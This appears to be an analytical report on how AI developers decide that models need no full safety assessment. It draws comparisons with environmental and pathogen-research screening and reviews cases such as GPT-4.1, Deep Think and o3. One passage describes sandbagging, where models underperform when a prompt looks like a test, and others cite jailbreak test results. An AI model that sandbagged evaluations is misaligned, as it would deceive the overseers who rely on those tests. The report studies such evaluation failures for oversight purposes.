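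Some developers appear to do the reverse of what Gass recommends. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published plans, quotes one framework that promises in-depth evaluations only if preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". That framework mentions elicitation through prompting, fine-tuning and tools only for the in-depth stage. If the company works that way in practice, its testing is least thorough at the preliminary stage, where missing a capability means that no in-depth evaluation follows. OpenAI's framework is better because it calls for strong elicitation in the automated tests run on every covered model.

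### Error rates that nobody can see

Suppose the developer in the first example fully assesses only the 135 models that its screen flagged, and finds that 40 were over the threshold and 95 were false alarms. It still does not know the sensitivity of its screen. The results would be the same whether 50 of the 1,000 models were over the threshold and the screen caught 80% of them, or 100 were over the threshold and it caught 40%.

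Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how badly it can mislead with a hypothetical group of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. A researcher who counted only the biopsied patients would conclude that the scan had caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

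If patients without biopsies had cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result, there were about 67 cancers in the abnormal group and about 50 in the normal group. The scan then detected 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

Following up a few negatives helps, but a single missed case can change the resulting estimate a lot. If the 40 biopsies in the normal group had found two cancers, the estimate would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no false negatives and reported 100% sensitivity after correction. One false negative would have cut that figure to 70%. A developer has far fewer models than a clinic has patients, so finding no error in one or two old negatives would establish very little. The estimate also depends on which negatives are checked.

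AI developers have a further difficulty that Cronin and Vickers could set aside, because a biopsy gives a fairly definite answer and a full assessment of a model often does not. An estimate of a screen's sensitivity can be no better than the full assessment used to check it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, because one evaluation will rarely settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, but it says the right combination is still unclear. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) considers current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

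### How small steps add up

The reassessment decision can fail in another way, even if every measurement is exact. Suppose a developer requires a full assessment after a fourfold gain in capability, as Anthropic did in 2025 using effective compute as the measure, and each new version improves on the last by 20%.

If the developer resets the baseline with every release, it always measures a 1.2-fold gain and never reaches the threshold, however many versions it releases. If the baseline stays at the last fully assessed model, the gains multiply. They reach 1.2⁷, or about 3.6, after seven versions, and the eighth version passes the threshold at 1.2⁸, or about 4.3. Google and Anthropic both chose the last fully assessed model as the baseline.

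Even with a fixed baseline, the first seven versions go without a full assessment, though the seventh is more than three and a half times as capable as the last model that experts examined. Whether that matters depends on how far below the danger level the baseline model was. At the Flash line's recent pace of about three weeks between versions, the eighth, the first to require an assessment, would arrive after about 24 weeks. A rule that also required an assessment every six months would then add little. With monthly releases, that rule would require an assessment sooner, at the sixth version, when the cumulative gain was about threefold.

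Companies define biological thresholds by how much a model helps an attacker compared with other resources, and this baseline can shift unnoticed because those resources keep improving. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost". As search engines and freely available models get better, the extra help from each new model may look constant or even shrink, while what an attacker can accomplish with it grows. OpenAI avoids this by comparing with the tools of 2021. Amazon and Meta, in the frameworks that the Forum reviewed, used whatever was currently available. The Forum also sees a drawback in using a fixed year, which becomes less relevant as the world around the model changes.

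### Weak elicitation

The formula treats sensitivity as a given, but in AI testing it depends heavily on how hard the testers try. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability applies only to one test configuration if it leaves out the method of elicitation. Models that fail without tools often succeed with a better set-up.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured part of this effect at the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. They also let the models submit many answers to each task and summarise earlier work when they ran out of space. They deliberately kept the set-up simple and did not tune it for each test.

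| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
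| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains at the top of the table varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two programming tests may be small partly because the budgets ordinarily used for them are generous. On 71 hacking exercises, which the institute had run separately, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. A score at that limit measures what the model managed within the budget, and the model could be capable of much more.

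For reassessment decisions, the comparison between generations matters more than the averages. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A developer that tests a new version and its baseline on the same limited budget may therefore see a small gain where a larger budget would reveal a big one. This can push the result towards "no" even though the comparison looks fair. McFadyen and colleagues recommend using equal budgets across a wide range, so that the tests can detect a gain at the top end.

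Their scoring probably overstates the models' abilities in one respect. They counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, and in half of the main runs they told the model whether each answer was right. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most tests. The more lenient scoring is fairly realistic for hacking, because an attacker who tries an exploit finds out whether it worked. It is less realistic for biology, where checking an answer can take weeks of laboratory work.

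Spending more on a test run does not always improve an AI agent's performance. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents on attack and defence tasks in computer security. On Cybench, a set of attack exercises, success rose with spending because agents had more time to explore and recover from mistakes. On a defensive test that required searching through security logs, extra spending often paid for more searches after the agent had already missed the crucial clue, and the most expensive runs did not necessarily do best. Testers therefore cannot apply a standard correction to a low-budget score and have to run the larger test.

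OpenAI accepts that one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capability. AI Lab Watch replies that the point of such testing is to find an upper bound. This is a good objection, because one success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a negative finding claims that nobody with realistic resources will get the model to do it. That claim needs an argument about how much more capability an attacker could elicit than the testers did. OpenAI says it accounts for this uncertainty and reassesses its evaluations as methods improve, but it doesn't specify how large an allowance it makes.

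### Proxies, new tools and test recognition

A proxy test can also be too easy. When it saturates, models score close to the maximum and further progress barely shows. If a baseline model scores 96% and a far stronger successor scores 98%, a developer looking for a material gain will not find one. Saturation is mainly a danger for screens that look for gains, such as the reassessment rules at Google and, formerly, Anthropic. With a fixed threshold, every new model exceeds it, so the developer gets constant alarms and has good reason to replace the test or raise the threshold.

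Other proxies have little to do with the danger. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in six common benchmarks by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. It found 17 questions on CBRN capabilities, 31 on offensive hacking and none on AI research or evading human oversight. Its conclusion that developers are "flying blind" goes too far, because the larger developers also run tests designed for these dangers. The finding is still a reason against relying on general benchmarks alone, which Google's framework permits at reassessment. General scores reflect broad skills that an attacker would find useful, but they could easily miss a gain that comes from specialised training in a field such as cybersecurity.

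A negative finding can also start out correct and become wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system assessed under restricted access may pose different risks once someone connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to other users. OpenAI's framework covers significant changes that the company itself makes to an existing model. But outside programmers can build better tools around a model without asking the developer, who then has to notice that the old result no longer holds.

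Testing a model on its own may also miss what it contributes to a larger system. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that chemical and biological evaluations generally examine one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several AI systems. Partly for this reason, they consider it unclear whether such evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

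Finally, some models may respond differently when a prompt looks like a test, so their scores may understate their ability in real use. OpenAI calls a significant gap between the two sandbagging if the model has both the ability and the tendency to produce it. The company proposes to find elicitation methods that overcome the problem, or else to base its judgement on a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without sandbagging. This error is harder to manage than one caused by a tight budget, because running the same test for longer does not remove it and honest testers may see no sign of it.

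### When tests overstate the danger

All of these problems make a model look weaker than it is. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, and the best evidence of this comes from a randomised trial in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

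The models barely affected the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Yet the researchers had picked these models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, and the best models outperform experts on some tests of this kind.

Hong and colleagues offer several explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On a task that required analysing genetic sequences, the models often produced incorrect sequences.

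The trial does not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers pooled the data after the fact and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models most likely gave a modest benefit, and a large one is unlikely for people like these using the models of that summer.

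More skilled users might have got more from the same models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But the work was easier than a real attempt would be, because the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, was one of two funders, though the funders had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

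Participants in the trial had access to o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI had judged below High that April, and the result is consistent with that judgment. The result also suggests that some of the precautionary positive findings of 2025 may have been false positives. The trial is too small to settle either question.

If biology tests generally overstate the danger, fewer models are over the threshold than their scores suggest, which lowers the prior and makes a "no" more likely to be right. That reassurance doesn't extend to cybersecurity. Much of the gap in the trial came from hands-on work that a chatbot could describe but not perform, whereas an AI agent that breaks into a test network is already doing most of what a real attack requires.

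## Do screeners in other fields lean towards negative findings?

Environmental agencies have screened projects for much longer than AI companies have screened models. Before a road, quarry or power station goes ahead, an authority decides whether it could do enough damage to need a full environmental assessment. In Italy and the United States, authorities usually decide that no full assessment is needed. As with AI models, a high share of negative findings does not by itself show bias.

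To find out whether screeners lean towards negative findings, we need to examine what they gain from those findings and what happened in the cases that received them. Researchers have described the motives in more detail than the outcomes.

### How often the answer is "no"

Italy's environment ministry screens projects that fall under national rather than regional control. *Director's Determinations for EIA Screening Under State Jurisdiction*, by Cacciuni and D'Anna, covers 793 screening procedures from 2004 to 2023. The ministry decided that 626 projects needed no full assessment and that 148 did, so 81% of its decisions were negative. The paper gives the negative share as 79% because it divides by all 793 procedures, including 19 that the ministry appears to have archived without a decision.

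The yearly number of negative decisions has risen, but their share of all decisions went from 82% in the earlier years to 79% in 2021–2023 (207 of 262). Cacciuni and D'Anna interpret the rise in number as "growing attention to sustainable and economic development", but the ministry is screening more projects. This is probably in part because a 2017 decree made it responsible for energy plants and infrastructure that regional authorities used to screen.

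In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has since 1970 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of whatever they build, fund or permit. An agency that screens a project may therefore also be the one that wants to build it, which makes its position similar to an AI developer's. The review has three levels:

- A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally does no significant harm. Staff check whether the project fits the category and whether any extraordinary circumstances apply.
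- An environmental assessment is a shorter study. It ends either in a "finding of no significant impact" or in a decision to do the full study.
- An environmental impact statement is the full study.

Nobody has a complete count of these reviews, because most agencies track only the full statements. The usual figures are estimates by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported them in *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014) as about 95% exclusions, less than 5% assessments and less than 1% full statements. The Council's estimate for exclusions was still over 95% in the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025).

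Some agencies do keep counts. GAO obtained figures from the Department of Energy and the Forest Service, and *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Fleischman, Struthers, Arnold and colleagues, 2020) covers a longer series of Forest Service decisions. The newest figures are from *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), written for the Clean Air Task Force, which campaigns for zero-emission energy. It analyses about 31,500 energy-related reviews, and most of the documents in its dataset date from 2000 to 2025.

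| Agency or sector | Period | Reviews | Exclusions | The rest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Fiscal years 2008–2012 | 9,060 | 95% | 2.6% assessments; 2.4% full statements or supplement analyses | GAO |
| Forest Service | Fiscal years 2008–2012 | 14,574 | 78% | 20% assessments; 2% full statements | GAO |
| Forest Service | 2005–2018 | 33,976 | 82.3% | 1.9% full statements; the remainder mostly assessments | Fleischman and colleagues |
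| Energy projects, all agencies | Mostly 2000–2025 | About 31,500 | 91% | 9% assessments and full statements | Zapatka and Landau |
| Energy projects, Department of Energy | Mostly 2000–2025 | 19,370 | 96% | 4% assessments and full statements | Zapatka and Landau |
| Energy projects, Bureau of Land Management | Mostly 2000–2025 | 11,375 | 87% | 13% assessments and full statements | Zapatka and Landau |

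### How the share depends on what gets counted

Many exclusions cover actions that few people would want to study at length, such as the Bureau of Land Management's exclusions for snow fences and nesting platforms for wild birds. Officials at the Department of Energy and the Forest Service told GAO that their agencies probably undercount exclusions because they do not record certain routine ones. At the Department of Energy, these include personnel and financial actions. Counting them would raise the department's exclusion rate without any change in how it screens projects such as power lines.

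For the same reason, the Forest Service's lower exclusion rate does not show that it is stricter. GAO attributes the differences between agencies to their missions and the kinds of projects they handle.

England's figures are the most lopsided. In the year to March 2023, local planning authorities received 395,624 planning applications, of which 332 (less than 0.1%) came with an environmental statement, according to the Office for Environmental Protection, a public watchdog. The authorities did not necessarily screen the other 395,292 and find them harmless. English law requires an assessment for a short list of project types, such as oil refineries and motorways. For a longer list, it requires one only if significant effects are likely, and the legal threshold is deliberately high.

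The law can also send the most harmful cases straight to a full assessment, before a screener sees them. *Land take and the effectiveness of project screening in Environmental Impact Assessment*, by Geneletti, Biasiolli and Morrison-Saunders, covers 217 projects that entered the assessment system of Trentino, a region of northern Italy, between 2001 and 2015. The region's thresholds sent 89 of them straight to a full assessment. Officials examined the other 128 case by case and required a full assessment for 18. Negative findings therefore made up 86% of the projects that officials screened, but only 51% of the whole sample.

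Italy's national system also has a list of projects that always get a full assessment. The 81% negative share there covers only the other projects, so one would expect it to be well above half.

### Why a screener might prefer a "no"

Requiring a full environmental impact statement is slow and expensive for an American agency. According to Zapatka and Landau, agencies finish a categorical exclusion in days or weeks, while the legal time limit for a full statement is two years, or three for an extraordinarily complex project. The Department of Energy paid its contractors a median of $1.4 million per full statement between 2003 and 2012.

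GAO found mostly qualitative information about the benefits of the reviews, such as encouraging public participation and catching design problems that would cost more to fix later. In a 2016 British study cited by the Office for Environmental Protection, 13% of respondents thought environmental assessment had led to extensive changes in project planning, and 42% thought it had led mainly to limited changes. An official who expects a full assessment to change little has a weak reason to order one.

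Some practitioners dispute that a negative finding is the easier option. *NEPA Myths*, a commentary from the field, points out that an agency that makes a finding of no significant impact must disclose the environmental consequences, as it would in a full statement, and also show that they are not significant. An agency that writes the full statement may go ahead even if the consequences are significant, and nobody can sue it for failing to write one.

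This is a fair point about the middle level of review, where a court may examine the finding. It is much weaker for exclusions, which need only minimal documentation and make up most of the negative findings. Google's reassessment decisions are more like exclusions in that the company can make them without new threat-specific tests.

#### Wide categories and vague words

An agency can also get more negative findings by widening its categorical exclusions. Moriarty (*NYU Law Review*, volume 79) argues that exclusions have steadily broadened and have invited agencies to abuse them to avoid NEPA's burdens. Agencies base most exclusions on their own experience of similar projects. Until April 2025, the Council's regulations, now rescinded, required agencies to publish evidence that a new category has no significant effect.

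Congress can also write exclusions into law. The Congressional Research Service explains that these do not have to meet the usual standard that actions of their type normally have no significant effect. A project that fits such an exclusion gets a negative finding because legislators wanted it to go ahead faster. These findings may cover some harmful projects, but they are not evidence of which way the officials who apply the law lean.

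Where no category settles the matter, the decision depends on what the screener considers "significant". Becker and Wood (2004), in *Screening and Scoping in Environmental Impact Assessment, 1999-2002*, collected the main data on how English and Welsh practitioners handle this. They sent a postal survey to every local planning authority, as well as to environmental consultants and the public bodies that authorities must consult. They asked respondents about their experience of screening, how they judged significance, and what constrained them.

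*Discretionary Judgement in Local Planning Authority Decision Making* (2005) notes that discretion lets planning authorities differ in when they demand an assessment. It classes authorities as precautionary, moderate or minimalist according to the share of their screenings that led to a full assessment. This helps describe how authorities differ, but it cannot show which of them were right, because an authority that rarely required a full assessment may be lax or may have received mostly small and harmless proposals.

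#### Questions that nobody asks

Projects can also go without an assessment because officers do not know they have to consider whether one is needed. In England, a developer can get outline permission for a project first and have the authority approve the details (the "reserved matters") later. The authority should then consider whether the details require an assessment. *EIA screening by local authorities*, published by IEMA, a professional body for environmental practitioners, reports interviews with nine authorities. Only one had considered the question at that stage, and officers at several others did not know that they had to.

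Nine interviews are too few to establish a national rate, and the officers who had not heard of the duty were hardly biased towards negative findings. But failing to screen a project has the same effect on it as a negative finding, and leaves no record. OpenAI's rule for derived models leaves a similar gap.

#### Projects sized or split to fit

Thresholds give developers a reason to adjust their projects. Suppose quarries above 10 hectares need a full assessment and a company wants to dig one of 12 hectares. It can shrink the quarry to 9.5 hectares, in which case the threshold has done some good, because the company destroys less land. Or it can apply for two quarries of 6 hectares each, so that neither needs a full assessment even though together they destroy as much land as the original.

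The Office for Environmental Protection says that English law could be clearer about whether a proposal is a separate project or part of a bigger one, and that judging this takes skill and experience. It does not estimate how often developers split projects, so the evidence shows that they have an opportunity to do so, but not how many negative findings result from splitting.

Applicants split projects too, and an official who clears both halves may simply not know about the plan for the whole. The remedy is to add the parts together, just as measuring against a fixed baseline adds up gains in AI capability.

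### Promises in exchange for a negative finding

Under NEPA, an agency can also obtain a negative finding by changing the project. Suppose a planned road would have a significant effect by draining a wetland. If the agency promises to build a replacement wetland, it can argue that the remaining harm is too small to require a full statement. American lawyers call the result a mitigated finding of no significant impact.

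Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, argues that the full statement has become a "penalty default", a requirement so unattractive that agencies will reduce a project's harm to avoid it. This effect was unintended, since NEPA's drafters meant the statement to force disclosure. If Karkkainen is right, a mitigated negative finding may be better for the environment than a full statement followed by an unchanged project.

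The benefit depends on whether the agency carries out the mitigation it promised and whether that mitigation works. Karkkainen notes that NEPA does not require follow-up monitoring, so nobody can be sure that the harm stays below the level that would have required a full statement. Critics add that these findings go against the law's aim of full disclosure. Karkkainen proposes requiring agencies to monitor the actual effects and adjust the mitigation if it falls short.

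English practitioners seem to share the concern. The Office for Environmental Protection asked them what the assessment system most needed. The most frequent answer, with 64 responses, was better monitoring and feedback on actual impacts. Stronger monitoring after consent, with effective enforcement, came second with 61.

Mitigated findings make the counts harder to interpret. A project that an agency redesigned to avoid harm is counted as a negative finding, just like a project that was harmless from the start. A rising share of negative findings could therefore mean that screening is influencing projects more, or that agencies are promising mitigation that nobody checks.

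OpenAI's exemption for deployments that an existing Safeguards Report covers is likewise no longer justified if users find a way around the safeguards.

### The screening of research on dangerous pathogens

Scientists sometimes alter a virus or bacterium to study how pandemics start, and the alteration can make it spread more easily or kill more people. Screening research on these enhanced pathogens is more like screening frontier AI than screening quarries is, because the worst outcome is a catastrophe and the screener has to predict what a project will produce before anyone has done the work.

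In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up an extra review for research involving enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a funding agency must refer any proposal that is "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such a pathogen. HHS then weighs the risks and benefits and gives the agency a nonbinding recommendation. The agency therefore screens projects it is considering funding.

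By January 2023, the department had reviewed three proposals, all referred by the National Institutes of Health, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Three referrals in about five years is very few, but an outsider can't calculate a referral rate without knowing how many proposals the funders considered and decided not to refer. The number may be low because very little research of this kind takes place, or because funders interpreted the test narrowly.

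GAO criticised the test itself, saying that the framework "allows for subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*). The department was therefore "without assurance" that it was reviewing every proposal it should. GAO recommended that the department develop and document a standard for "reasonably anticipated".

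This criticism shows how dangerous proposals could escape review but does not establish that any did. A vague test could also lead a cautious funder to refer too many proposals, but there were only three referrals, so that was probably not the main problem. OpenAI's undefined "plausible chance" has the same weakness.

Three years later, outsiders still had too little information. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) called on the department to publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of this research.

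### What would show a bias

To show bias, a researcher needs information about the cases as well as the answers. One possible sign is bunching, an unusual number of cases just below a threshold. If the threshold is 10 hectares and a region has 30 quarries between 9 and 10 hectares but only four between 10 and 11, the difference is unlikely to be natural.

Developers, rather than screeners, may cause bunching just below a threshold. If the reported sizes are accurate, companies have planned their quarries to fit the rule, and the screener has applied it correctly. If officials estimate the figure themselves and their estimates bunch just below the threshold, the officials may be skewing them. An AI developer both builds the model and runs the tests, so if scores bunched just below its alert thresholds, it might have designed the model to stay under them or skewed the test results.

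None of the environmental studies described above tests for bunching. Zapatka and Landau found that solar projects with higher generating capacity were more likely to get a more demanding review, which is evidence that screening responds to size, as it should. This finding does not show whether developers kept some projects small to avoid review, or whether agencies let through medium-sized projects that needed a closer look. They also caution that a high exclusion rate is not a success in itself, and that a few major projects can have an outsized impact.

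#### Harm in the cases that passed

The Trentino study gives some evidence of harm among the projects that passed the screen. Trentino's officials had 45 days for each case and worked mainly from existing data, with no formal public participation. Geneletti and colleagues later measured land take, meaning the farmland, forest and other natural land that each project converted to artificial uses. They overlaid each project's outline on a land-cover map from 2000, so their measure did not depend on the developers' or officials' predictions.

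The averages in the table follow from the totals that they report for the 128 projects that officials examined case by case.

| Project type | Projects screened | Sent to full assessment | Average land take if sent on (hectares) | Average land take if cleared (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski areas | 37 | 7 | 32.3 | 5.2 |
| Small urban developments | 37 | 6 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| Quarries | 40 | 4 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
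| Roads | 14 | 1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |

Among ski areas and urban developments, the projects that officials sent on for full assessment took much more land than the ones they cleared. Among quarries, the cleared projects took about three and a half times as much land on average as those sent on. But four quarries are not many, and a single road is too few to support any conclusion.

Of the findings in these studies, the quarry result comes closest to evidence of wrong negatives. But Geneletti and colleagues acknowledge that officials may have sent the four quarries on for full assessment because of risks to health or water, which the study did not measure. The study also sets no standard for how many hectares should have led to a full assessment, so its results don't show how many of the 110 negatives were wrong.

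The study is more persuasive about cumulative harm. Geneletti and colleagues report that the cleared projects caused 40.8% of all the land take in the sample, but the hectares in their results add up to about 31% (656 of 2,086). The cleared projects' share is close to 40.8% if ski areas are excluded and only the other three project types are counted. Even 31% is a large share for projects that never had a full assessment.

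Each of those decisions could have been right. A 6-hectare project may not need a long study, but 110 such projects together take more than 650 hectares. In that case, the fault lies in reviewing projects one at a time, and more impartial officials would not correct it.

#### A second opinion on the same case

A more direct test is to give the same files to a second team that does not know the first team's answers and has no stake in the result. Some disagreement is inevitable when the criteria are vague, so which way the teams disagree matters more than how often. Suppose they disagree on 20 files out of 100. If both lean equally, the first team would have said "no" in about half of the 20. If it said "no" in 18 of them, it leans more towards "no" than the second team.

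This comparison works even if nearly all the files are harmless, so it is much more informative than the overall share of negative findings. It doesn't show which team is right, so the second team should have better evidence or more time. In Gujarat, India, for example, economists had pollution audits checked by independent measurement.

The British survey did not make such a comparison, because each authority reported on its own practice and its own mix of proposals. In the pathogen case, GAO warned of inconsistent interpretations, but the referral count does not show whether a second reader would have referred more proposals. The Italian ministry's figures and the American exclusion rates include only the first screener's answer. They could equally come from screeners who lean heavily towards "no" or from careful screeners who see mostly harmless projects.

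## What does the record of AI developers' negative determinations show?

Environmental agencies have made thousands of screening decisions, but researchers know little about which ones were wrong. AI developers have made far fewer, and the public record covers mainly the larger releases of a few companies. Researchers can examine individual AI decisions more closely, however, because the companies have published test scores for some models and outsiders have also tested some of them.

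### Models that skipped the full process

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models for programmers, without the system card that usually accompanies its major releases. OpenAI said it omitted the card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI had published safety reports for earlier fine-tuned models. GPT-4.1 also scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on a benchmark of software tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*.

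SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, then tested GPT-4.1 on its own initiative and found it three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass security safeguards and allow intentional misuse. When OpenAI later added the model to ChatGPT, it reported some safety scores. According to VentureBeat, the model scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people but only 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. All of these results measure how easily users can get around the model's safeguards, not whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

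OpenAI's determination on that question was probably right. In the same month, OpenAI stated that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. This was very probably true of GPT-4.1 too, but OpenAI published no test of the model that could have independently supported its determination.

Google similarly relied on earlier results for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and acknowledged this in their model cards. It was less open about the 12 February 2026 update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning. Gallagher describes the episode in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether companies keep their safety promises. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning,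 compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the group asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, Google said that it had also run extra safety tests and that these supported the launch.

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed seven days later, and Google gave it a separate card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. The evidence is circumstantial, and a reasoning test reveals little about a model's capabilities in weapons or hacking. Still, Google's framework calls for staff to consider general benchmarks, and by that measure a gain of more than 50 points would be hard to call immaterial. Google's second reply also shows that a developer may have evaluated a model without publishing the results, so outsiders cannot treat a lack of published results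 as proof that no evaluation took place.

xAI gave the weakest reason on record for a negative determination. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Other companies decided that a model needed no test or that its results were below a threshold, whereas xAI decided that its model was not covered after the model had exceeded the limit.

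A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit. One score cannot show that results cluster just below a threshold, but an external reviewer would want to see a result this close to the limit repeated on a fresh set of questions.

### Strong scores and a "no" in 2025

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, one day after publishing its general statement that its models did not pose severe risks. It found that o3 was below the High threshold in every category, although it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to make known biological threats. The test scores did not obviously support the finding that o3 was below the threshold. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed the four biology tests that OpenAI reported. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and did so well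 on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy.

Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI Lab Watch website, accepts that such a model might still be safe, but he objects that OpenAI did not explain why it thought so or what result would have changed its mind. He found the same gap in OpenAI's cybersecurity findings. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. OpenAI wrote that its models did not succeed at these exercises often enough, but it did not state what success rate would be enough.

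Google DeepMind explained its negative determination for Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a CBRN weapon. The company mentioned open-ended testing by experts but published only the scores from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat human experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Their comparison somewhat overstates the model's performance relative to the experts, who took a harder version of one test.

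In a single report in May 2025, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Stein-Perlman objects that Anthropic mostly did not explain its test thresholds and repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4, so a somewhat weaker model could be on either side of the threshold.

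#### Comparing the reports with a common standard

Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Under STREAM, a report should state, for example, how many questions a test has, how the developer drew out the model's ability, and how human experts scored. For most tests, two analysts rated the report separately, and the team then settled disagreements. The companies could comment on the draft ratings.

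Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report, so it was evidently possible to publish most of the information. Individual tests met far fewer. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least in part, for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

No report met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of the evidence that would show its conclusion was false. The last omission is the most serious for a negative determination, because without a stated threshold a developer can describe almost any score as reassuring. If the developer had stated that 60% on some test would have reversed the conclusion, readers could check the score and argue about the threshold.

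The comparison has limits. The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, McCaslin had helped create the standard, and the three reports were among the most detailed available. The comparison also measures only what the companies disclosed, which may be much less than they knew.

#### Low scores that came from weak testing

Some of the published scores were too low because of how the companies ran the tests. Stein-Perlman gives several examples, which he admits are cherry-picked:

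- Meta ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities on the basis of tests that other researchers later repeated with better elicitation. On one set, the score rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability. When it gave the model credit for several attempts, the score was about 0.72.
- Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of research tasks where METR, an independent evaluator, had measured 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable.

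Stein-Perlman believes that Meta's model was not dangerous, which would make the determination right even though the evidence for it was worthless. A company's run of negative findings that turned out well therefore does not by itself show that the evidence behind them was good.

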